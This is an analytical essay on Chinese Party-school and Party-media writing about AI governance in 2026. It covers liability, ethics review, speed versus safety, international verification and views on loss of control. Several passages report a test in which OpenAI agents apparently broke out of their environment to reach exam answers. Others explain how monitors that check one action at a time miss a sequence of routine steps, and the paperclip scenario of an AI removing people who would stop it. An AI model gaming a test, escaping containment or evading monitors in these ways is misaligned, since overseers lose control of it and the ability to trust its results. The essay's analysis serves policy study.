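Li observes that it is hard to say who is responsible when an automated system makes a mistake, and that this uncertainty adds to the public's distrust of AI. Li wants legislation to settle who is responsible but proposes no rule.

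On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published an opinion on how courts should handle disputes involving AI. According to Zou, judges should generally hold someone liable only if they were at fault, unless another law provides otherwise, and should consider how people were using the system and how autonomous and transparent it was. The opinion also gives specific guidance for some common cases. A person who makes and publishes a recognizable digital likeness of somebody without consent infringes that person's rights. A company whose generative AI defames someone is liable if it fails to take prompt measures, such as stopping the output, after the victim complains.

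Suppose a hospital's AI misses a tumor. Under a fault rule, the patient has to prove that someone, such as the hospital or the developer, failed to take proper care. If the developer tested the system thoroughly and nobody could have foreseen the error, the patient may get nothing. Under strict liability, the main alternative, the developer would pay even if it had been careful. Weng leans toward strict liability for the gravest risks, since he would keep developers liable for life.

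The court's factors do not remove the difficulty. High autonomy could excuse the doctor, who had little influence over the result, and count against the developer, who chose to build a system that acts alone. But the developer could argue that no careful engineer would have predicted what such an autonomous system did. Zou concedes that judges will have to work out case by case what "autonomy" and "transparency" mean.

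This approach is reasonable for ordinary products but much less reassuring for a catastrophe. Liability encourages care because a company expects to pay for the harm it does, but no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth 50 billion yuan has a system with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing 5 trillion yuan of damage. The expected damage is 5 billion yuan a year, but because the developer can lose at most 50 billion, its own expected loss is only 50 million a year, a hundredth of the expected damage. If it considers only its own costs, it will spend far too little on prevention, however strict the law is and however long its liability lasts.

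Fines do not close the gap either. The revised Cybersecurity Law caps them at 10 million yuan for a network operator whose neglect of its security duties has especially serious consequences, and at 1 million for the individuals directly responsible. The personal fine may deter managers more than the corporate one. For dangers on the scale that Weng describes, the state would have to inspect systems beforehand or require insurance, and Li proposes neither.

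### Ethics review

Li proposes that two kinds of body review the ethics of AI. The AI Ethics and Governance Work Committee would carry out periodic ethical reviews and risk assessments. Li seems to mean the committee of that name at the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a learned society that can criticize a project but has no legal power to halt it. Companies and research institutes would also set up their own independent ethics bodies and voluntarily disclose ethical problems that arise during research. Li wants engineers in particular to learn to recognize such problems.

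The disclosure proposal is the most interesting because it would bring out information while a developer can still change the system. It is also the proposal that companies have most reason to ignore, since a laboratory that reports that its new model deceived its testers invites attention from regulators, journalists and competitors that it could avoid by keeping quiet. Li relies on companies to come forward and suggests no penalty for concealment or protection for employees who speak up.

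An ethics body inside a company has a similar problem. The company appoints and pays its members, so the body's independence becomes doubtful when a lot of money depends on its decision. Li could have built on rules that took effect in December 2023, which offer a partial remedy. They require outside experts to re-examine certain sensitive research after an institution's own committee has approved it, including research on highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. Extending this requirement to models that can carry out cyberattacks or copy themselves would probably do more than adding another internal committee.

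### Speed and safety

No Central Party School author is known to have proposed a general pause in AI development or a ban on superintelligence. The closest proposal is Weng's worldwide freeze, which would be temporary and begin only after a danger appeared. He Zhe's case-by-case legislation could keep particular products off the market but would not restrict the models themselves.

Li looks at speed as an economist would, and the essay opens with the money at stake. The market research company IDC expected worldwide AI investment to rise from $315.8 billion in 2024 to $815.9 billion in 2028, which works out at about 27% a year, and expected China's to exceed $100 billion by 2028. The State Council's target is for China's core AI industries to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Li writes that the major countries are all trying to seize the dominant position.

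Li does not think safety rules would make China lose. The argument is roughly that companies hesitate to invest when they cannot tell what the law will allow or who will pay for an accident, so clear and stable rules would help them build faster. Li also argues that China would gain influence abroad, because a country with a working system has something to offer when others write international standards.

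Much of this is plausible. A hospital will buy a diagnostic system more readily once it knows who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis. But the argument works only for rules that reduce uncertainty without burdening companies much. A rule that required six months of testing before release would also be clear and stable, but it would delay a company by six months. If a foreign competitor faced no such rule, safety would conflict with winning the race, and Li gives no advice for that case.

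Li's own formula, though quite orthodox, implies a conditional pause if taken literally. Li calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". A baseline means that developers should go as fast as they can as long as safety never falls below a certain level, so a system that cannot meet that level has to wait, whatever competitors are doing. Elsewhere Li speaks of a "dynamic balance" that maximizes the benefits of AI and minimizes its risks, which is not a usable instruction, since the way to minimize the risk is to build nothing. A school author could use the baseline to argue for a conditional pause without contradicting any slogan, but the pause would have force only if somebody fixed the level and somebody else had the authority to enforce it.

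The official line also leaves the balance between speed and stability undecided. A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website in July 2026 described speed without stability as recklessness and stability without speed as stagnation, which rules out only extremes that hardly anybody defends. Li's wording suggests a preference for moving faster. Li wants the government to practice "developmental supervision", meaning regulation that helps the industry grow, and "agile governance", meaning rules that officials adjust as the technology changes. Agile governance can also support caution if officials tighten rules as quickly as they relax them.

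### Developing countries, the United Nations and technology restrictions

Li wants China to take an active part in writing international AI standards and to offer its own approach as a model. The main channel Li names is the digital side of the Belt and Road, China's program of infrastructure and investment abroad. Through it, China would share its experience of governing AI and work with partner countries on research, applications and ethics. Li hopes this will narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

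According to World Bank figures cited in Qing Yuan's *Qiushi* article *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Poorer countries often lack computers, electricity and data in their own languages, and then have to follow rules that others have written.

Chinese help would give such countries more choice. It could also leave them dependent on Chinese models, data centers and engineers, much as Li says China must avoid depending on American technology. Their dependence would vary with the kind of help, a distinction Li doesn't draw. Beijing could cut off access to a Chinese data center much more easily than it could take back an open model.

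Li speaks of "multilateral cooperation" but never mentions the United Nations, although Chinese diplomats have long wanted the UN to be the main forum for AI rules. Qing Yuan calls the UN framework the most authoritative and representative, but admits that it has struggled to coordinate the other bodies. Talks on a single technical standard can take years. Meanwhile, regional groups, summits and industry alliances issue their own declarations, and in 2026 China added another body, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. A new organization may act faster than the UN, but unless governments agree on which body does what, it adds to the fragmentation Qing Yuan complains of.

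Wang Yukai, a specialist in digital government, published *Common Issues and Response Strategies in Global AI Governance* (2026) in the journal of the Tianjin Party School. The journal gives the Central Party School as Wang's first affiliation and lists two terms on a national expert committee advising on digital policy. Wang traces the problems countries share to how fast AI changes and how widely people use it. This is a more conciliatory starting point than blaming a rival, because every government faces those two conditions. The Central Party School also has an institute for international strategy, but its staff have no known proposal for an AI agreement.

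Li opposes "technological fragmentation and blockades", evidently with American limits on chip exports in mind, and wants closer technical exchange with the world's leading AI companies and laboratories. This is somewhat at odds with Li's calls for special funds for Chinese chips and basic software, less reliance on foreign technology, and tighter control over data and where it flows.

Self-reliance is compatible with open trade if it is a form of insurance. A country may prefer open trade and still prepare for a supplier to cut it off, and American restrictions have given China good reason to do so. The data controls are harder to reconcile with the rest. Like the American chip controls, they restrict the movement of something AI developers need. China defends them on grounds of privacy and national security, and Washington also cites national security for its chip controls. Condemning the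 chip controls while keeping the data controls requires a test for when a security reason is genuine, and Li gives none.

### Cooperation between rivals

AI accidents can cross borders, so two rival governments each have an interest in how careful the other is, even if they agree on nothing else. Qing Yuan, unlike Li, develops this argument for cooperating with a rival.

Whether that shared interest leads to restraint depends on how each side ranks the outcomes. Suppose two states can each race or hold back, and both are so afraid of an accident that they score the outcomes like this: 4 if both hold back, 3 for racing alone, 2 if both race, and 1 for holding back alone. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back has an expected score of 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing has an expected score of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is more than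 one half, so the two states can cooperate, but only if each thinks the other will probably hold back.

If both sides fear accidents less and most want to win, so that racing alone scores 4 and joint restraint scores 3, racing is better by one point whatever the other side does. Confidence in the other side's restraint then no longer helps. Such a state would hold back only if a breach would hurt it, for example because the other side would find out and start racing too.

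The two states may also perceive different levels of risk. Qi Haotian, a Peking University specialist in international relations, argues in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism", 2025) that when this happens, actors' willingness to cooperate and their safety measures become unequal too, and friction grows. In the example above, a frightened state would be wise to expect a confident one to race, and would probably race too. Research that brings the two governments' views of the danger closer together might therefore do as much good as a treaty.

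Both versions depend on each side knowing what the other is doing, and this is the plans' weakest point. Satellites could count missile silos during the Cold War, but they cannot show whether the computers in a data center are training a dangerous model or recommending films. People can copy a finished model onto a few disks, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result. An inspector who got close enough to be sure might also learn trade or military secrets, so the host would have good reason to refuse. Governments could make the largest training runs hard to hide by tracking large chip purchases and heavy electricity use, but this would reveal little about smaller projects or what a company did with a model after training it.

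This problem would affect Weng's worldwide freeze most. A government that ignored the freeze would get ahead of those that obeyed it. Because any region could trigger it, a government could also report an extreme risk just to stop a competitor. The others would need a way to check the report before switching anything off.

Li does not address the problem of verification. One partial answer is that some kinds of cooperation need very little checking because each side has its own reasons to do its part. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command system, but the promise is fairly easy to believe because a country would be no safer if its own software could start a nuclear war. Shared testing methods are another example. A Chinese laboratory that adopts a better American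 test for deception learns more about its own models, whether or not the Americans use the test honestly. The exchanges with foreign laboratories and the joint standards that Li proposes could begin with such tests.

Warnings about flaws are harder to share. Qing Yuan writes that in 2026 single flaws in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries, and that incompatible national rules on reporting such flaws delayed the response. Prompt sharing would have helped everybody, but an unrepaired flaw is also a weapon, and governments treat it as one. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report security flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, and has forbidden people to pass undisclosed flaws to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. Qing Yuan blames the decline in trust on countries that impose export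 controls and form exclusive clubs, and says the decline has hurt work on military AI and joint risk assessment. Qing Yuan does not mention China's own secrecy about flaws.

An agreement between China and the United States would not be enough. Su and Jia, who criticize the nuclear analogy, warn that thinking of AI as a second Cold War leaves out everyone except the two main rivals. Companies, other governments and anyone with a copy of a capable open model could continue work that the two countries had agreed to stop.

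## How other Party outlets answer the same questions

Li Shenglong, the school economist, published in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, the sister journal of *Qiushi*. Professors from ordinary universities write about AI there too, so comparing them with the school's authors helps separate the school authors' own views from what Party publications print in general. *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of the Party's Central Committee, and *People's Daily*, the committee's newspaper, carry more authority than the school's own newspaper.

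Five texts from 2026 deal most directly with whether AI could surpass people, whether people could lose control of it, and what to do about it.

| Author | Post | Outlet and date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and head of a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance | *People's Daily*, 9 January (interview) | Superintelligence |
| Yang Jianlei | Professor of computer science, Beihang University | *Red Flag Manuscripts*, 11 June | China's path in AI |
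| Zhong Yan | Not stated | *Qiushi*'s website, 24 July | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Qing Yuan | Not stated | *Qiushi*, 16 November | Global AI governance |
| Zhang Hongshi | Party secretary and president, Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences | *People's Daily*, 1 December | "Safe and controllable" AI |

One or two texts from an outlet are not enough to show its institutional position. *People's Daily* prints thousands of articles a year, and a search for "loss of control" will mostly find authors who worry about it. The newspaper also relies on outsiders. Its account of superintelligence came from Zeng, and at the end of July it interviewed Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, about the risks of AI and China's responsibility. The newsletter Pekingnology translated that interview. When *China Daily* ran English excerpts from Zeng's interview in February, its editors added that the views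 were not necessarily the newspaper's.

Differences between the texts may also come from their dates or their editors. Yang wrote before both the break-in and Xi's Shanghai speech, and Zhong wrote a week after the speech. Two of the website's editors, Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming, handled both Zhong's comment and a web version of Qing Yuan's essay, so these two texts may partly reflect the editors' interests.

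### Can AI surpass people?

Yang wants to correct two popular mistakes, the panic that machines will replace people and the blind faith that algorithms can solve everything. Yang thinks either could lead to strategic misjudgment, and that people should stop treating AI as a kind of being and look at how it works. A large model is a statistical system in which algorithms provide the structure, chips do the calculations and data supplies the experience. Training compresses an enormous amount of data into regularities, which the system uses to predict new cases. Yang concludes that AI is a new tool of production and has no consciousness, values or moral responsibility of its own.

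This is a fair description of a large model, but it sets no limit on what the model can do. Yang says AI already recognizes patterns far better than people do, and argues that it remains a tool even where it outperforms its user.

Zeng partly agrees. In the China Daily excerpts, Zeng distinguishes general AI, an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches the human level, from superintelligence, which would surpass people in every respect, resemble a living thing and develop its own consciousness. Zeng thinks people would probably be unable to understand many of its thoughts and actions.

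In Zeng's 2021 survey with Sun Kang, superintelligence only had to outperform people. Zeng's definition now also requires consciousness, which makes the warning easier to dismiss, since a reader who shares Yang's view of machines can reply that no conscious machine will ever exist. Zeng's main worry is that greater ability would magnify even a slight difference between a system's goals and human values, and this does not depend on consciousness.

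On 24 July, two Party outlets described AI's abilities quite differently. In the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, the reporter Wang Meihua wrote that AI is good at summarizing and piecing together what people already know but cannot create something from nothing. Wang was thinking of students who have AI write their essays and lose the ability to think for themselves. Zhong wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that an AI can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a route its designers never imagined. Both can be right if Wang means new ideas and Zhong means new plans, though a security official would care more about the plans.

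Xi's speech also changed the vocabulary. A Xinhua commentary of 18 July quotes four questions from it, the first being how people should get along with machines once machines begin to think. Zhong repeats the questions, and Qing Yuan uses the phrase "when machines begin to think" without putting it in quotation marks. The phrase is rhetorical and does not settle whether machines can think, but an author who wants to insist that they only calculate now has to do so despite a line from the general secretary that suggests otherwise. Yang wrote five weeks before the speech and did not face this difficulty.

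The school's authors write less about these subjects than Yang or Zeng. The closest they come to Zeng's subject is He Zhe's passing remark that a connected robot dog might be cleverer than the people around it. They also do not discuss forecasts from abroad, whereas Zhong reports Elon Musk's prediction that AI may surpass human intelligence in every area by 2030.

### Could people lose control?

Zhong's comment, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), starts with the Hugging Face break-in. Zhong compares OpenAI's agents to a student who climbs out of an exam hall, runs to the teacher's office and searches the drawers for the answers. A student would know this was wrong. Zhong uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to explain how a machine could do the same without ill will.

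Suppose a very capable AI has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It keeps acquiring raw material, land and energy because they let it make more paperclips. Anyone who tries to stop it is an obstacle to that goal, so it has a reason to remove that person. It ends by turning the earth into a dead ball of rock covered in paperclips, without needing hatred, pride or consciousness at any step.

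The example weakens the reassurance readers might take from Yang. Zhong accepts, as Yang would, that AI has no malice, but still worries because a system that pursues a goal persistently and has enough tools can do great harm while doing its ordinary work.

Zhong concludes from this that even if every sentence people say to an AI were guaranteed to be safe, what it finally does might not be. Reading a public file, testing a connection and copying a configuration may each look routine to a monitor that checks one action at a time, but together they may amount to a burglary. Weng's proposed audit would trace the steps behind a decision, which suits a medical diagnosis better than a job involving thousands of actions. None of the school's scholars explains as clearly as Zhong why an obedient machine might become dangerous.

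Zhong also gives both sides of the expert dispute. Geoffrey Hinton, speaking in Shanghai in 2025, put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, said that people who expect AI to take over the world are projecting human behavior onto machines. Zhong sides with those who call the risk real, mainly because more and more people think so, which is a weak reason. The paperclip example would have been a better answer to LeCun, since it does not assume that a machine would seek power for its own sake. LeCun could still object that engineers choose a system's goals and would be unlikely to choose that one. But the agents in July had an ordinary goal, which was to do well in a test.

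Wang Xiaowei, who approaches AI through ethics and the social study of technology, describes the gradual route to losing control in a companion piece to Yang's essay in the same issue of *Red Flag Manuscripts*. Wang observes that people now adopt new AI products before anyone has had time to examine the risks. They hand writing, translation, research and programming to a model, which may weaken their own abilities. Some also confide in AI and come to prefer a relationship without the waiting, misunderstanding and responsibility that real ones involve. If Wang is right, the "super individuals" whom Yang expects to oversee the machines will be losing the skills they need to notice a mistake.

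The most alarming sentence in the five texts is in *Qiushi*. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", which might even threaten human survival. The sentence ends a list of cross-border dangers that also includes faked recordings of politicians, AI-driven attacks on water and power systems in several cities, and autonomous weapons that could turn an algorithm's misjudgment into a wider conflict. Qing Yuan uses the list to argue that no country can manage these risks alone.

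The July break-in is good evidence for the sentence's claim about present models, though Qing Yuan does not mention it. The claims about the future have less support, because Qing Yuan does not explain how an intelligence explosion would work or why it would change a system's goals.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Two of the school's authors, Li Shenglong and Weng, had stated similar fears in 2025, but less prominently. Li gave the danger half a sentence in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, and Weng published in a specialist journal that few officials are likely to read.

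There is some doubt about how to translate Qing Yuan's term, 智能爆发. As jacquesthibs notes, some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "intelligence burst", a period of very fast progress in which machines don't necessarily improve themselves. The context favors the stronger meaning. Qing Yuan writes earlier in the essay that AI can improve through successive versions of itself, that advanced agents already show signs of continuous "self-evolution", and that existing assessment methods therefore cannot predict their future abilities.

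It is not clear who Qing Yuan (青原) is, or whether a Central Party School scholar wrote the essay. *Red Flag Manuscripts* gave Yang's job title and *People's Daily* gave Zhang's, but *Qiushi* gave only Qing Yuan's name. It is probably a pen name, which Party publications often use for articles by their own staff or by a group of writers. On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website republished the first part of the essay as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"). The byline was 是说新语, apparently a column name that puns on the title of a fifth-century collection of anecdotes, and a note at the end referred readers to Qing Yuan's full text.

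The sentence about human survival was hardly a slip. The editors had eleven days to reconsider it before the second printing. Foreign readers had noticed it in that time, but the editors left it unchanged.

It may still be the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, a possibility jacquesthibs also mentions. Zhang's essay somewhat supports that reading. It appeared in *People's Daily* two weeks after Qing Yuan's and deals with the same speech by Xi, but contains nothing about an intelligence explosion or human survival. If the leadership had approved a new line in November, a provincial Party official writing about AI safety in December would probably have echoed it. However, one omission is weak evidence, because newspapers often hold essays for weeks before printing them.

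### What should be done?

Zhong asks in the title who should take the blame, and largely blames American policy. In Zhong's account, the European Union regulates so strictly that it discourages innovation, while the United States lets the market lead and pays too little attention to safety, as the break-in proves. One incident is weak evidence for this, because OpenAI had deliberately lowered its agents' safeguards for a test, and a company in a more strictly regulated country might do the same. To support the charge, Zhong would have to name a rule elsewhere that would have prevented the test or strengthened its isolation. China's 2023 measures on generative AI would not have done so.

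Zhong's own recommendations are moderate. Leading companies should develop AI prudently and fit their models with guardrails, and agents should have clear limits on what they may decide, with records that let people trace what they did. Zhong thinks refusing to develop or use AI is never the right response.

Zeng goes further than Zhong or any known school author. Zeng told *People's Daily* that it would be better to slow down a little and lay a solid foundation for safety than to rush into a situation that nobody can reverse. In Zeng's view, countries with advanced AI have a particular duty to prevent reckless work on superintelligence while there are no rules for it. Zeng also thinks that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone would take cooperation, and wants an effective international institution to coordinate the work.

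Zeng is the only one of the five who examines a technical method. Developers now teach models human values mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Zeng expects this to be ineffective for superintelligence. One likely reason is that people cannot reliably judge work they do not understand, so they would reward whatever looked right. But Zeng thinks developers can deal with leaks and false information by repeatedly attacking a model, repairing it and testing it again.

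As a long-term ideal, Zeng hopes that a superintelligence would develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, and so move from complying with ethics to having a morality. This is much harder to act on than the advice to slow down. Nobody has a test that distinguishes real altruism from a convincing display of it, and a machine that worked out its own morality might reach conclusions its makers would hate. The hope is also in tension with what Zeng, who by then had a chair at Renmin University, said at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July. Guancha, a Chinese news site, reports that Zeng told the forum people must never forget their responsibility to control AI, and that the risk of AI replacing people and driving them extinct has always existed. Zeng may mean that people should control AI for as long as they can, and rely on its morality after that.

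Weng's ethics module imposes rules from outside, an approach Zeng expects to fail with a superintelligence. Weng's physical cut-off avoids that weakness. Zeng's interview and the other four texts describe no safeguard as concrete as the cut-off or Weng's offline backup for a city's water and power. He Zhe's proposal to legislate on what may connect to AI is also more specific than most of what the higher-ranking outlets printed.

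Qing Yuan's remedies are far milder than the warning. They include sharing tools that trace software flaws and detect deepfakes, using AI to monitor risks and respond to emergencies, and letting industry experiment within red lines, which Qing Yuan does not specify. Using AI to supervise AI could help a great deal with deepfakes, where speed is the main difficulty. It is riskier with systems that may develop goals of their own, since the supervisor could have the same fault.

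The essay contains a warning about an intelligence explosion but no red line on self-improvement, which would have followed naturally. Chinese companies are openly moving toward self-improving AI. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Nothing in the essay would require either company to slow down, or even to tell the government what it had found. Li's plan wouldn't require this either, but Li had not said that human survival might be at stake.

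Zhang writes more like a regulator, and argues that safety requirements should apply to a model from research through testing and use until its retirement. Engineers should build these requirements into software frameworks and computing infrastructure instead of adding them afterward. Companies would bear the main responsibility and make safety assessment part of development and operation. Much of this resembles Li's essay of the year before, but Zhang's entry requirements for high-risk uses, unlike Li's guidance, would give officials grounds to keep a system off the market.

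Zhang supports sharing information about risks with other countries as long as it does not harm China's security or development interests. Qing Yuan suggests starting cooperation on subjects that few governments find sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and using success there to build trust. Such trust builds slowly, and neither side would learn much about the other's most capable models from a joint flood warning system.

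Events soon happened in a different order. Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the essay appeared. The next day Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.
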